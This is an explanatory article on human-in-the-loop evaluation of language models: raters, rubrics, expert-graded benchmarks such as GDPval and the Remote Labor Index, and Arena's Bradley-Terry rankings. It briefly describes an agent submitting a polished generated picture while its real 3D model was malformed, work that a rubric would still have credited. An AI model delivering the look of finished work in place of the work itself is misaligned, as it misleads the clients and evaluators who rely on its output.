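# Human-in-the-loop evaluation of language models and the pursuit of top benchmark scores

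## What human-in-the-loop evaluation is

Human-in-the-loop evaluation of a language model is any test whose result depends on human judgement. A language model is a program that writes text in reply to a request, called a prompt. Some tests, such as multiple-choice exams, need no human judgement once written because a computer can mark them against an answer key. Other tests ask for a letter, a summary of a contract or a repair plan, which have no answer key, so people vote between two answers, grade a finished piece of work, or check another program's marks.

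Most published tests are benchmarks. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), a review of 445 language model benchmarks, treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon of interest. In GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of school word problems, and the metric is whether the model's answer exactly matches the stored one. A leaderboard is a table that ranks models by their scores.

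Exact matching is the most common metric. Bean and colleagues found it in 81.3% of the benchmarks they reviewed, while 17.1% used a language model to mark answers and 13.0% used human ratings. Only 1.8% relied on human ratings alone. Benchmarks of this kind have an outsized place in public comparisons of models because they include the voting site Arena, GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. In the last two, experts assess a model's work on professional tasks.

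### Why an answer key is not enough

Much of what people ask of a language model has no single right answer. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, sorted the prompts customers had sent to OpenAI's models. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%, while classification and question answering, the tasks a computer can mark most easily, made up about 18%.

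A model's answer can be scored by counting how many words it shares with a stored good answer. Miller and Beebe-Center (1956) tried this on translations in *Some Psychological Methods for Evaluating the Quality of Translations*. Their stored translation of a French sentence was "The house is on the right." The wrong translation "The house leans to the right" shares four of its six words and so scores 0.67. When five people with a good command of German and English translated another sentence, they scored between 0.73 and 0.86, so the method penalized good translations for using different words. Pooling six stored translations raised the ceiling to about 0.95 but left the translators' ranking largely unchanged. Miller and Beebe-Center also saw that a machine could produce most of the right words in an unintelligible sentence.

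Newer metrics compare meanings as well as words. They still do not reliably measure factual correctness or sound reasoning, according to *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field. A person can recognise that two different answers are both good.

### Raters, verdicts and rubrics

A rater is a person who judges a model's output for an evaluation. Raters may be volunteers, paid workers or professionals in the field, and the right choice depends on what they are judging. A layperson can say whether a medical answer was clear and reassuring but may miss a dangerous omission, so *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* recommends experts for clinical safety and ordinary users for satisfaction.

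A verdict is a single judgement by one rater. It can be a number on a scale, a pass or fail, or a pairwise comparison, in which the rater picks the better of two outputs or declares a tie. Scales record degrees, but two raters may understand a "4" differently. Pass or fail works well when the criterion is clear-cut, but otherwise loses nuance. Pairwise comparison helps raters who struggle to apply an absolute scale, but it doesn't show whether either output was any good.

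A rubric is a written list of criteria against which a rater marks an output. The idea comes from educational measurement. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) say that a rubric's criteria should be put into words, organised, independent of one another, and checkable by different evaluators with the same result. A holistic rubric gives one overall mark, an analytic rubric gives separate marks for qualities such as accuracy and clarity, and an atomic rubric reduces every criterion to a yes-or-no question.

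In blind rating, the rater does not know who or what produced the output. Organisers usually also randomise the order of the answers, because raters can favour an answer for its position on the screen. A machine grader is a language model that judges other models' outputs in place of a person. Machine graders are cheap and fast, but they can share human weaknesses, including a preference for longer answers.

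### Where people stand in an evaluation

People can take part in an evaluation at three points. First, they can write and check the tasks. For *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026), a benchmark of instruction following, experts wrote 1,559 rubric criteria for 75 prompts, so human judgement shaped the scores before any model had answered.

People can also judge the outputs, as they do every year at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), where researchers enter translation systems in a common test. In 2025, raters read each translated passage beside its source, marked every error as minor or major, and then scored the passage from 0 to 100 (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*).

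Lastly, people can check a machine grader by judging a sample of the same outputs and comparing the two sets of verdicts. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) compared the verdicts of 11 language models with 20 sets of human judgements. Agreement was good on some tasks, such as judging whether an answer followed instructions, and close to nil on others, such as medical safety. They recommend checking the grader against human judgements for each new task.

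An evaluation often combines these jobs. An expert may write the rubric, a machine grader may apply it to thousands of outputs, and a few raters may inspect a sample. Two benchmarks advertised as expert-evaluated can therefore involve very different amounts of expert work.

The phrase "human in the loop" also has two other meanings, which lie outside this subject. In one, a person helps the model to solve the task. *CentaurEval* (2025) is a coding benchmark built on tasks that neither a person nor a coding agent should be able to solve optimally alone, so its score measures how well the two perform together. *UpBench* (2025) uses the established name "centaur" for such settings and distinguishes them from settings in which people supervise an agent. In the other meaning, a person supervises a system already in use. For example, an employee might review a customer-service model's risky or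 unusual replies. The employee does this to catch failures as they occur, whereas a rater judges replies to measure the model.

### From a rater's screen to a published score

Suppose a company wants to know which of two models, X and Y, writes better everyday messages. It first samples 400 prompts from real requests. This choice limits what the score can measure. One prompt is a request for a note telling tenants that the water will be off on Tuesday from nine to twelve while a plumber replaces a valve.

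Next, each model generates an answer. Model X writes three plain sentences giving the day, the hours and the reason. Model Y writes a longer note with a heading, an apology and a tip about filling the kettle beforehand, but leaves out what time the water comes back. Software then blinds the pair by removing the models' names and randomly choosing which answer goes on the left, in this case X's.

The rater then sees the prompt, the two answers, and buttons for left, right and tie. The company instructs raters to put correctness before tone. This rater notices the missing hour and clicks "left". Software records this judgment with the prompt, the names of the models, their positions and the rater's number.

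Aggregation turns the verdicts into a score. Say that over the 400 prompts, with one verdict each, X wins 210 comparisons, Y wins 150 and 40 are ties. If a tie counts as half a win, X has a win rate of

(210 + 20) / 400 = 57.5%.

With 400 verdicts, the 95% margin of error is a little under five percentage points either way, so X is probably ahead, though perhaps not by much. The company should publish that margin beside the score, but only 16.0% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. When dozens of models compete, as on Arena, the organisers fit a statistical model to all the comparisons and publish one rating per competitor.

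The same two notes could instead be scored with a rubric of five yes-or-no criteria: the day, the starting hour, the finishing hour, the reason and a polite tone. Model X meets all five and scores 100%, while model Y meets four and scores 80%. The tip about the kettle doesn't affect the score because no criterion mentions it. In the pairwise version, a hurried rater might have liked the tip, overlooked the missing detail and clicked "right", and the win rate would have included that mistake without any sign of it.

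### Reliability and validity

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it reflects what its makers set out to measure. If the company ranked answers by word count, anyone could repeat the count and get the same figure, so the measure would be almost perfectly reliable. But it would not be valid, because it would rank model Y's note first even though that note doesn't tell the tenants when to expect their water.

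Human raters can develop the same fault. *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* warns that raters who like longer answers can show stable preferences even when length has nothing to do with correctness.

Something similar happened at WMT in 2025, where the organisers first ranked the competing systems by automatic metrics. One system, Shy-hunyuan-MT, came first in all but one language pair, but Kocmi and colleagues report that it did considerably worse than the top systems when people scored the translations. The organisers had already cautioned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) that automatic scores might favour systems that produce several candidate translations and use a quality estimate to choose among them. Some participants had built one of the ranking metrics into their systems as a reward.

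The preliminary ranking described human evaluation as "more reliable". In stricter measurement terms, its advantage here was validity, meaning that human scores came closer to measuring the intended quality. Those scores could still be noisy, since the correlation between raters ranged from 0.17 (English to Maasai) to 0.96 (English to Egyptian Arabic).

Validity is hard to establish because qualities such as helpfulness are abstract. In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) borrow a procedure from the social sciences. Evaluators should first define the quality explicitly, then name its observable signs, and only then build an instrument to record them. The instrument includes the written guidelines, the raters' training and the rule for combining verdicts. On this view, the company's instruction to put correctness before tone is part of the instrument, and a different instruction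 could reverse the result even with the same raters and answers. Validity also depends on what the measurement is used to claim. Users' satisfaction may be a valid measure of how helpful an answer seemed but not of whether it was true.

### A short history

These problems first arose in machine translation. In the 1956 study, Miller and Beebe-Center asked bilingual judges to score translations from 0 to 100. The judges disagreed widely and complained bitterly about the task. A second group, who never saw the French or German originals, gave much the same scores, which suggested that both groups were largely rewarding good grammar.

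Ten years later the psychologist John B. Carroll ran a more careful experiment for ALPAC, a United States advisory committee on language processing. ALPAC's *An Experiment in Evaluating the Quality of Translations* (1966) reports that Carroll trained 36 raters for an hour on practice sentences and did not tell them where each translation came from. They rated intelligibility separately from fidelity to the original, on nine-point scales with written descriptions for most of the points. Among raters who knew no Russian, the three human translations averaged between 7.36 and 8.30 for intelligibility and the three machine translations between 4.73 and 5.72. Carroll advised using at least three or four raters. WMT has continued this kind of human evaluation since 2006. Its raters now mark errors before they give a score from 0 to 100, and Kocmi and colleagues expect this to make the score more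 robust.

In a landmark 2022 study of general-purpose language models, Ouyang and colleagues had about 40 contractors compare the outputs of OpenAI's GPT-3 with those of InstructGPT, a version trained on human feedback. The contractors preferred a small InstructGPT model to a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size. They preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time when the two models were the same size.

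Public voting followed when Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023) opened Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), a website where any visitor could put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site revealed the models' names after the vote. Zheng, Sheng and colleagues argued that open-ended replies are very hard to judge with a program. The first leaderboard ranked nine models with the Elo rating system used in chess, based on 4,700 votes collected over about a week. A later paper, *Chatbot Arena* (2024), reported that the crowd's votes agreed well with those of expert raters.

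### The same judgements train models

Human judgements are also used to train the models that raters later evaluate. Ouyang and colleagues did this through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Labellers first wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Labellers then ranked several outputs for the same prompt, and the researchers used these rankings to train a reward model to predict which output a labeller would prefer. They then adjusted the language model to earn higher marks from the reward model, producing InstructGPT. Labeller preference was both the training target and the main measure of success, and the same team of contractors supplied both. To test whether the model had merely learned those individuals' tastes, the researchers hired other labellers who had produced no training data, and they preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.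 This is good evidence that the model had not just fitted particular people, but the new labellers came from the same vendors and answered the same kind of question, so it may still have fitted what such raters tend to like. Training and evaluation can overlap in the same way when answers are marked against rubrics. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* pairs its 75 test prompts with 1,000 training prompts in the same format, and uses the rubric marks as the reward. Training raised scores substantially on prompts of that kind. It also raised scores on benchmarks that independent teams had designed, which is stronger evidence that the model had improved.

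## How experts grade a model's work

The meaning of a score depends on what evaluators ask the rater. When experts judge finished work, such as a legal memo or a 3D model, evaluators commonly ask three kinds of question. In a comparison, the expert chooses the better of two pieces of work. For an acceptance question, the expert judges whether a client would take the work as it stands. For a criteria question, the expert checks whether the work meets each criterion in a rubric.

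An acceptance rate counts only work that meets a fixed bar, so it doesn't rise when a model improves from hopeless to nearly good enough, whereas a rubric gives credit for partial success. Among well-known benchmarks, GDPval uses comparisons, the Remote Labor Index uses acceptance rates, and HealthBench uses rubrics.

### GDPval: comparison with a professional

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) built *GDPval*, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, around 44 occupations in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of United States GDP. They chose occupations that involve mostly computer work and pay the most in total wages, and recruited professionals to supply the tasks. Each professional needed at least four years' experience in the occupation (the average was 14) and had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. Fewer than one applicant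 in ten contributed tasks to the full set.

A task consists of a request, any files it needs, and the professional's finished work, or deliverable. A language model first checked each task for likely faults, such as a missing file or a job that would take only five minutes. People then reviewed the task at least three times. A generalist checked that it followed the project's rules, and a professional in the same occupation checked that it was realistic and that a colleague could do it with the material supplied. Another reviewer sent it back for changes until it was good enough. The full benchmark has 1,320 tasks. OpenAI published 220 of them, five per occupation, and used these for its human grading.

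Other professionals in the same occupation graded the work. Each grader received the request, the files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, then ranked the deliverables and explained the ranking in writing. Besides correctness, graders often considered structure, style and appearance. Each comparison took more than an hour on average.

Every model attempted each task three times, and three graders judged each attempt. For each model this gives

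3 attempts × 3 graders × 220 tasks = 1,980 comparisons.

The repetition averages out lucky attempts and unusual graders, but it adds no new tasks, so the result is less certain than it would be with 1,980 separate tasks.

The main measure is the share of comparisons that a model wins or ties. Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, at 47.6%. Patwardhan and colleagues also write that models matched or beat the professionals in "just over half the tasks", which is inconsistent with the 47.6% figure.

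Counting a tie as a full success raises the score. In the earlier example of two models writing everyday messages, model Y won 150 comparisons, lost 210 and tied 40. GDPval's rule would give Y 47.5%, even though it lost clearly. More generally, if two equally good professionals tie in a share *t* of their comparisons, each of them scores

(1 − *t*)/2 + *t* = 50% + *t*/2.

If they tie a tenth of the time, parity is at 55% rather than 50%.

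A broad question also mixes different strengths. Claude Opus 4.1 stood out for appearance, such as document formatting and slide layout, and GPT-5 for following instructions and calculating correctly. A client who cares more about correct figures than attractive slides might sensibly choose the model with the lower score.

A deliverable that loses a comparison can still be usable. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to re-examine the deliverables with which GPT-5 had lost. These experts called about 29% of them bad or catastrophic, found roughly half acceptable but weaker than the professional's, and thought 23% were better. GPT-5's win rate was 39%, but if its winning deliverables were also usable, about 80% of everything it produced was usable. GPT-5's score therefore depends on whether the standard is matching the professional's work or being good enough to use.

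The blinding was imperfect because the researchers removed models' names from the files but left style and content alone, to keep the work as the models had produced it. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok. A grader who knew these habits could have guessed which model had done the work, or at least that no human had. Bias for or against that model could then have affected the verdict. Evaluators could measure how often graders can identify the source by asking them to guess it after each verdict.

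### The Remote Labor Index: acceptance by a client

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on complete freelance jobs. Agents are models that can use software and work through many steps on their own. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, recruited 358 freelancers on the platform Upwork and bought samples of their past work. After adding some work from elsewhere and removing unsuitable projects, they had 240 projects, in fields including architecture, product design, video, audio and game development. Each project has a client's brief, the input files and the professional's deliverable. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The researchers keep 230 projects private so that developers cannot train models on them.

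A rater reads the brief, opens both deliverables and knows which one is the professional's. The instructions tell the rater to think like a reasonable client and give one of three grades:

- 1: the agent's work falls short of the professional's, and a reasonable client would not accept it;
- 2: it satisfies the brief as well as the professional's work does, and the client would accept it;
- 3: it meets the standard for a 2 and is also better overall.

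Three raters grade each project independently, and the majority decides. The automation rate is the percentage of projects that receive a 2 or a 3.

Raters here use the professional's deliverable as the standard, whereas in GDPval they compare it with the model's work without being told which is which. If the professional left out something minor, raters should not penalize the agent for a similar omission. This keeps them from demanding perfection, but because they know which work came from a machine, their expectations of AI can affect the grade.

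Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed rubrics for each project. They found that a deliverable could meet the listed points and still fail professional standards, particularly in design, where quality is hard to put into words. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the Center for AI Safety's July 2026 update on the benchmark, describes a project in which a client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude and malformed. The picture would have received full credit under a rubric item such as "includes a realistic picture of the bathroom", but a rater who opened the 3D file would have seen the problem.

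Raters had up to 20 minutes for each verdict and took 11.4 minutes on average. This is short for projects that often took days, but the early agents' failures were easy to spot. More than a third of the deliverables were incomplete, and some videos lasted eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes. The instructions also told raters to stop as soon as they found a fatal flaw. Mazeika and colleagues expected grading to take longer as the work improved.

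The researchers also reviewed every success and re-graded 50 randomly chosen projects, finding none that raters had wrongly failed. A sample of 50 shows with 95% confidence only that the rate of such mistakes was below 5.8%. The best agent's automation rate was 2.5%, so in principle the raters could have missed more successes than they recorded. The finding that agents failed nearly all the projects is safe, but the order of the agents is much less certain, because the leader, Manus, completed about six projects and the next two agents about five each.

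### From 2.5% to 41.3%

Scores on the Remote Labor Index have since risen quickly.

| Date | Best agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The July figure comes from the Center for AI Safety, and Clark (2026) reported it at the time as 16.1% in *Import AI 464*. Anthropic released the latest model on November 9 with *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The 41.3% is from the results table on the model's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*. The same table gives 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

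Human raters at Scale Labs, which developed the benchmark with the Center for AI Safety, graded the runs up to July. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* says that trained experts do all of its grading manually. Anthropic's product page doesn't name the graders of the November run and refers readers to the model's system card, a technical report, for its methods. Scale's raters probably graded that run too, because most of the projects are private and the Center for AI Safety directs developers to Scale for evaluations. If Anthropic graded the run itself, or used a machine grader, the 41.3% score would not be directly comparable with the earlier ones.

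Better models only partly explain the rise. In the first round, agents could spend at most $30 on a project, and one set-up had a default time limit of an hour. By July, each agent had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised its work before submission. The budget had risen to $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to use. The research group Epoch AI also thought, in its review *what do economic value benchmarks tell us*, that the first evaluations had probably not drawn out the models' full abilities.

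Scale publishes no margin of error for the automation rate. If we treat the 240 projects as a random sample of such work, the 95% margin around 41.3% is about six percentage points either way. Fable 5.2's lead over Opus 5.5 is far larger than that. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra differ by about one project.

### HealthBench: criteria with weights

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, tests how models reply in 5,000 conversations about health. A group of 262 physicians wrote the rubrics, with separate criteria for each conversation. Every criterion carries between −10 and 10 points. A reply earns positive points for doing something useful and loses points for doing something harmful. A machine grader then decides which criteria the reply meets, and the score is

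points for all criteria met / total of the positive points available.

Suppose a user describes chest pain. A rubric might give 10 points for advising an emergency call, 5 for asking about other symptoms and 5 for using plain language, and deduct 4 for naming a diagnosis with false certainty. A reply that advises the call and uses plain language but names a diagnosis too confidently scores (10 + 5 − 4) / 20 = 55%.

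The weights show the physicians' priorities, so others can dispute them. But raising the weight of one criterion can change which of two models ranks higher, even if their replies stay the same.

Later rubric benchmarks include HealthBench Professional. A commenter in Hacker News' *System Card* discussion listed scores from Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5, including 62.7% on HealthBench and 66.0% on HealthBench Professional. Scores can depend heavily on how evaluators combine the criteria. On a legal benchmark in the same list, Mythos 5 met 92.0% of the criteria on average but met every criterion in only 16.91% of the tasks.

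These two figures are compatible. If a task has 21 criteria and a model has an independent 92% chance of meeting each one, it will meet them all about 17% of the time (0.92^21 ≈ 0.17). A lawyer who can easily fix a missing point may care more about the 92%, but for one who wants to file the document unread, the relevant figure is the 17%.

### One ring, three results

One of the Remote Labor Index's published projects shows how the same deliverable can win, be unacceptable and score 80%. A client wants a new version of an engagement ring, with a marquise-cut stone (a pointed oval) in place of the rectangular emerald-cut one. The brief asks for a 3D model and realistic pictures in rose gold and yellow gold.

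Claude Fable 5's ring would probably win a comparison with earlier models' work, since the Center for AI Safety calls it much better than the designs of previous AIs. It would lose to the professional's ring, which is better still.

On the acceptance question, the Center for AI Safety says that Fable 5's ring would not pass as finished work. It criticises the low-effort, rounded design of the prongs, the small claws that hold the stone.

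Suppose an evaluator writes a rubric for a ring design with five equally weighted criteria: a marquise-cut stone, a 3D model, a rose-gold picture, a yellow-gold picture and prongs of professional quality. If the ring meets all but the last, it scores 80%. If the prongs count for 10 points and each other criterion for 5, it scores 20 / 30 = 67%. If the evaluator forgets to include the prongs in the rubric, it scores 100%.

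All these results are correct for the same ring, so a developer could truthfully advertise the win or the 80% even though a jeweller would send the design back.

Published results can diverge in the same way. Anthropic reports two scores for each of five models on AA-Briefcase, a test of knowledge work. These are the percentage of rubric criteria met and an Elo rating, which is based on comparisons. Claude Opus 5.5 has the highest Elo rating, 1800, but is fourth on the rubric with 61.2%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scores slightly higher on the rubric, with 61.8%, but its Elo rating is only 1611. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means Opus 5.5 would win about three in four comparisons with Gemini 4 Carbon. The table doesn't show whether people or machines did the grading, but in either case the comparisons reflect some quality that the rubric largely leaves out.

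The ring earned a respectable rubric score but was still rejected, and Epoch AI has reported similar results from testing models on its own staff's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, found that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average against Epoch's rubric. The following month Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that none of six models, including the newer versions of both, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

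### Does the method change the ranking?

These benchmarks differ in their tasks and raters as well as their questions, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the question. In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, Popp, Keck and colleagues at the German institute Fraunhofer IIS tried to isolate it by keeping the texts the same and changing only the evaluation method. They had four models answer a question about a page from the institute's internal website. Each model answered 20 times, and the researchers kept one of its best and one of its worst answers, for a total of eight texts.

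Separate groups of raters then judged the texts for honesty and comprehensibility, each using one of four methods. They scored each text, answered yes or no to whether it met a criterion, chose the better text in every possible pair, or picked the best and worst from sets of four. The researchers also used two other methods, interviews and written comments, to learn how raters had made their decisions.

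GPT-4 came first overall and Mistral last under all four methods. Pairwise comparison put Luminous second, while the other three methods put Llama 2 second. With only five people interviewed for each method, this difference could easily be chance. The study suggests that the choice of method matters little when models are far apart in quality but may matter when they are close, as models at the top of a leaderboard often are.

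The choice of texts probably had a larger effect. GPT-4 won because it was consistent. Other models' best answers usually did better than either of GPT-4's, but their worst answers did far worse. If the researchers had kept only each model's best answer, GPT-4 would probably have lost first place under every method.

### What a verdict costs

Expert comparisons are expensive. In GDPval, a professional's first comparison on a task took 109 minutes on average, which Patwardhan and colleagues value at $86 using median wages. At that price, the 1,980 comparisons for one model would cost about $170,000. This is a rough figure. Graders presumably work faster when they see a task again, which would lower the cost, but experienced professionals also earn more than the median.

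At the same hourly rate, an 11.4-minute verdict for the Remote Labor Index would cost about $9, and three verdicts on each of 240 projects would cost about $6,500. Much of this saving comes from raters quickly rejecting bad work, so it should shrink as agents improve. HealthBench requires expensive physician time to write the rubrics, but a machine grader can then mark any number of models cheaply.

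The Fraunhofer study allows a closer comparison because all its raters judged the same eight texts for €12 an hour. Popp and colleagues also estimated how many raters each method would need to compare the four models reliably.

| Method | Time per rater | Pay per rater | Raters needed | Total pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score each text | 26 minutes | €5.29 | 32 | €169 |
| Answer yes or no to each criterion | 33 minutes | €6.52 | 382 | €2,492 |
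| Pick the best and worst of four | 38 minutes | €7.65 | 285 | €2,179 |
| Choose the better of each pair | 61 minutes | €12.28 | 299 | €3,673 |

The pairwise method cost the least per verdict but the most overall, because it needed so many more verdicts. Its raters judged 28 pairs on ten qualities, or 280 verdicts at about 4 cents each, while those who scored texts one at a time gave 80 verdicts at nearly 7 cents each. The exact totals are not very reliable, because the estimates of how many raters are needed come from a very small study. The strain on the raters is easier to believe, since three of the five people interviewed about pairwise comparison found it tedious or exhausting, and some admitted to skimming the texts.

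## How public votes become a ranking, and how firm the ranking is

Arena doesn't pay for its pairwise comparisons, because visitors use its models for free and some of them vote. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) reports more than five million votes for its text leaderboard. Each visitor compares at most a few of the site's roughly 300 models, so Arena has to infer one ranking from millions of separate choices between two answers.

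### From a visitor's question to a listed score

Arena's visitors write their own prompts, and the site chooses which two anonymous models answer. Visitors can continue the conversation before they vote. Besides picking a winner, they can declare a tie or reject both answers with separate buttons (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). According to *Chatbot Arena*, the organisers ask for comparisons because they could hardly get such a large crowd to apply one rubric.

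*Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena's policy as of April 2026, requires at least one of the two models in each comparison to be publicly available. In at least 20% of comparisons, both must be. Public models usually have an equal chance of appearing, but Arena may show new or leading ones more often.

A model joins the leaderboard when its rating is stable, which takes at least 1,000 votes and usually more. Once Arena starts testing a public model, it will not stop the test or withhold the score. Developers can also enter unreleased models under an anonymous label. If such a model later becomes public, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a later version of the policy, keeps these rules but restricts the leaderboard to developers' own models that are available worldwide.

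Arena can retire a model if the public can no longer use it, if the same series has a newer version, or if several developers have cheaper models that beat it. Votes on retired models still count when Arena calculates the ranking because they help measure the strength of the remaining models, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*.

Arena doesn't count every vote in its ranking. It limits how many votes it counts on the most frequently repeated prompts, which removes about 10% of all votes. It also drops conversations in which the visitor tried to find out which model was answering, which make up less than 4%. Since September 2025 it has removed votes from people whose choices look arbitrary.

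In May 2026 Arena began to count votes from ordinary one-model chats. It had been interrupting 10% of these chats to show the user two answers instead of one. These users tended to prefer the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena now estimates both biases and corrects the scores for them.

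### The Bradley-Terry model

The Bradley-Terry model gives each competitor one number for its strength. If models A and B have strengths a and b, the probability that A wins a comparison is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)),

where e is about 2.718. Equal strengths give 50%. Only the difference matters, so adding the same amount to every strength leaves all the predictions unchanged.

Nobody knows the strengths beforehand. A computer therefore looks for the set of strengths that would have made the recorded votes most probable. For convenience it maximises the logarithm of that probability, called the log-likelihood:

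the sum, over all votes, of y ln P + (1 − y) ln(1 − P).

Here P is the predicted probability that the first model in the pair wins, and y is 1 if it won, 0 if it lost and ½ if the two tied. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes the same rule with the numbers doubled, so that a win counts as two wins and a tie as one win and one loss. The Arena data used in the paper has only one label for ties, although visitors have two buttons for them. A tie between two excellent answers therefore has the same effect on the scores as a tie between two useless ones.

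In the earlier example of two models writing everyday messages, model X had the equivalent of 230 wins and 170 losses, with ties split evenly. The log-likelihood is 230 ln P + 170 ln(1 − P), which is highest when P is 230/400, or 57.5%. The difference in strength is then ln(0.575/0.425) = 0.302.

With only two models, this is just the win rate in another form. The method becomes useful with many models, because it can compare two that have never been matched directly. If X usually beats Z, and Z usually beats W, the fitted strengths predict how often X would beat W.

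### The 400-point scale

Arena publishes its scores on the scale that chess players use, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, or a 91% chance of winning. If A and B now stand for the published scores, the formula becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)).

This is the same model as before. Since 10 equals e^(ln 10), and ln 10 is about 2.303, multiplying a strength in the first formula by 400/2.303, or about 173.7, converts it to points in the second. Model X's lead of 0.302 is therefore about 52.5 points.

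Huang and colleagues give the conversion as 400 times the strength, without dividing by ln 10. That is correct if the strengths are exponents of 10, but their formula for P uses e. Taken literally, their conversion would mean that a 400-point lead gives odds of only 2.7 to 1. The order of the models is the same either way, but anyone calculating win rates from published scores needs the conversion that includes the division.

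Arena also adds a constant to every score. In the version Huang and colleagues describe, the constant sets the score of Mixtral 8x7B, an older model, to exactly 1,114. A score of 1,500 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with other scores.

News reports often call these numbers Elo ratings. Arena used Elo at first, but Elo gives recent games more weight. Bradley-Terry ignores the date of a vote, which makes sense if each listed model stays the same.

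### What the calculation assumes

The calculation assumes that the votes are a fair sample. Arena shows some pairs more often than others, so it gives less weight to votes on pairs that have come up more often. According to the policy, this keeps the scores unbiased however Arena chooses the pairs. But the weighting can't correct for who visits the site or what they ask. The organisers expected most users to be hobbyists and researchers, and 77% of the conversations in *Chatbot Arena* were in English. They also warned that prompts typed into a chat page may differ from those that businesses and specialists use.

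The comparisons must also connect all the models. If A were compared only with B, and C only with D, we could not tell from the votes whether A was better than C. Strictly, every group of models must have lost at least once to a model outside the group. A model that had never lost or tied would have no finite score, because a higher strength would always fit its record better. Arena has enough votes to avoid this problem, but a new model may never have been compared directly with one retired in 2023. Its lead over the old model is then estimated through a chain of comparisons with other models.

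The least realistic assumption is that a model has the same strength against every opponent, on every prompt and for every voter. *Chatbot Arena* compared GPT-4 with Llama 2 70B, a weaker open model, on 30 prompts from each of several topics, using a machine grader. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the time on programming games in Python but only 53.3% on film recommendations. On Arena's scale, these are leads of nearly 600 and about 23 points. Thirty prompts per topic are too few to give exact figures, but no single number could describe both results.

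Arena can calculate margins of error that are valid even when the Bradley-Terry model is false. These margins apply to the scores that best summarize the votes with one number per model. They do not guarantee that the Bradley-Terry formula predicts the result between any particular pair of models.

### How small the gaps are

The formula shows how little can separate the models at the top. This is the top ten of Arena's text leaderboard for the week ending September 6, 2026, from *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report by the Chinese technology site IT之家.

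| Rank | Model | Score | Interval | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Fable 5 | 1507 | 1502–1512 | 27,189 |
| 2 | Claude Opus 4.6 (High) | 1505 | 1501–1509 | 72,099 |
| 3 | Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 1504 | 1493–1515 | 2,906 |
| 4 | Claude Opus 4.7 (High) | 1502 | 1498–1506 | 60,103 |
| 5 | Muse Spark 1.2 (xHigh) | 1499 | 1489–1509 | 3,240 |
| 6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1498 | 1495–1501 | 76,015 |
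| 7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 1494 | 1490–1498 | 61,238 |
| 8 | Gemini 3.8 Flash (High) | 1494 | 1485–1503 | 5,125 |
| 9 | Claude Opus 5 (High) | 1493 | 1488–1498 | 35,174 |
| 10 | Muse Spark 1.1 | 1492 | 1487–1497 | 24,064 |

First and tenth place are 15 points apart, so the predicted win rate of the first model over the tenth is

1 / (1 + 10^(−15/400)) = 52.2%.

A visitor who compared the two models on 100 prompts would be expected to prefer the leader about 52 times. If only head-to-head votes between the two counted, the margin of error would shrink to the size of this lead after about 2,100 votes. For the two-point gap between first and second place, that would take about 116,000 votes.

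The gaps were only a little wider in the week of November 16 to 22, when the top ten scores ranged from 1527 to 1501, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). That gives the leader a 53.7% chance of beating the tenth model. Claude Opus 4.6 (High) lost only two points after early September but dropped from second place to eighth as new models entered above it.

Scores are further apart on other Arena leaderboards. In early September, GPT-6 Astra led the front-end web development leaderboard with 1797 points, while the tenth model had 1625. With that lead, GPT-6 Astra would be expected to beat the tenth model 73% of the time. Its score was based on only 1,199 votes and had a margin of error of 24 points either way, but its lead over the tenth model was much more secure than the text leader's, which was based on 27,189 votes.

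### Confidence intervals and shared ranks

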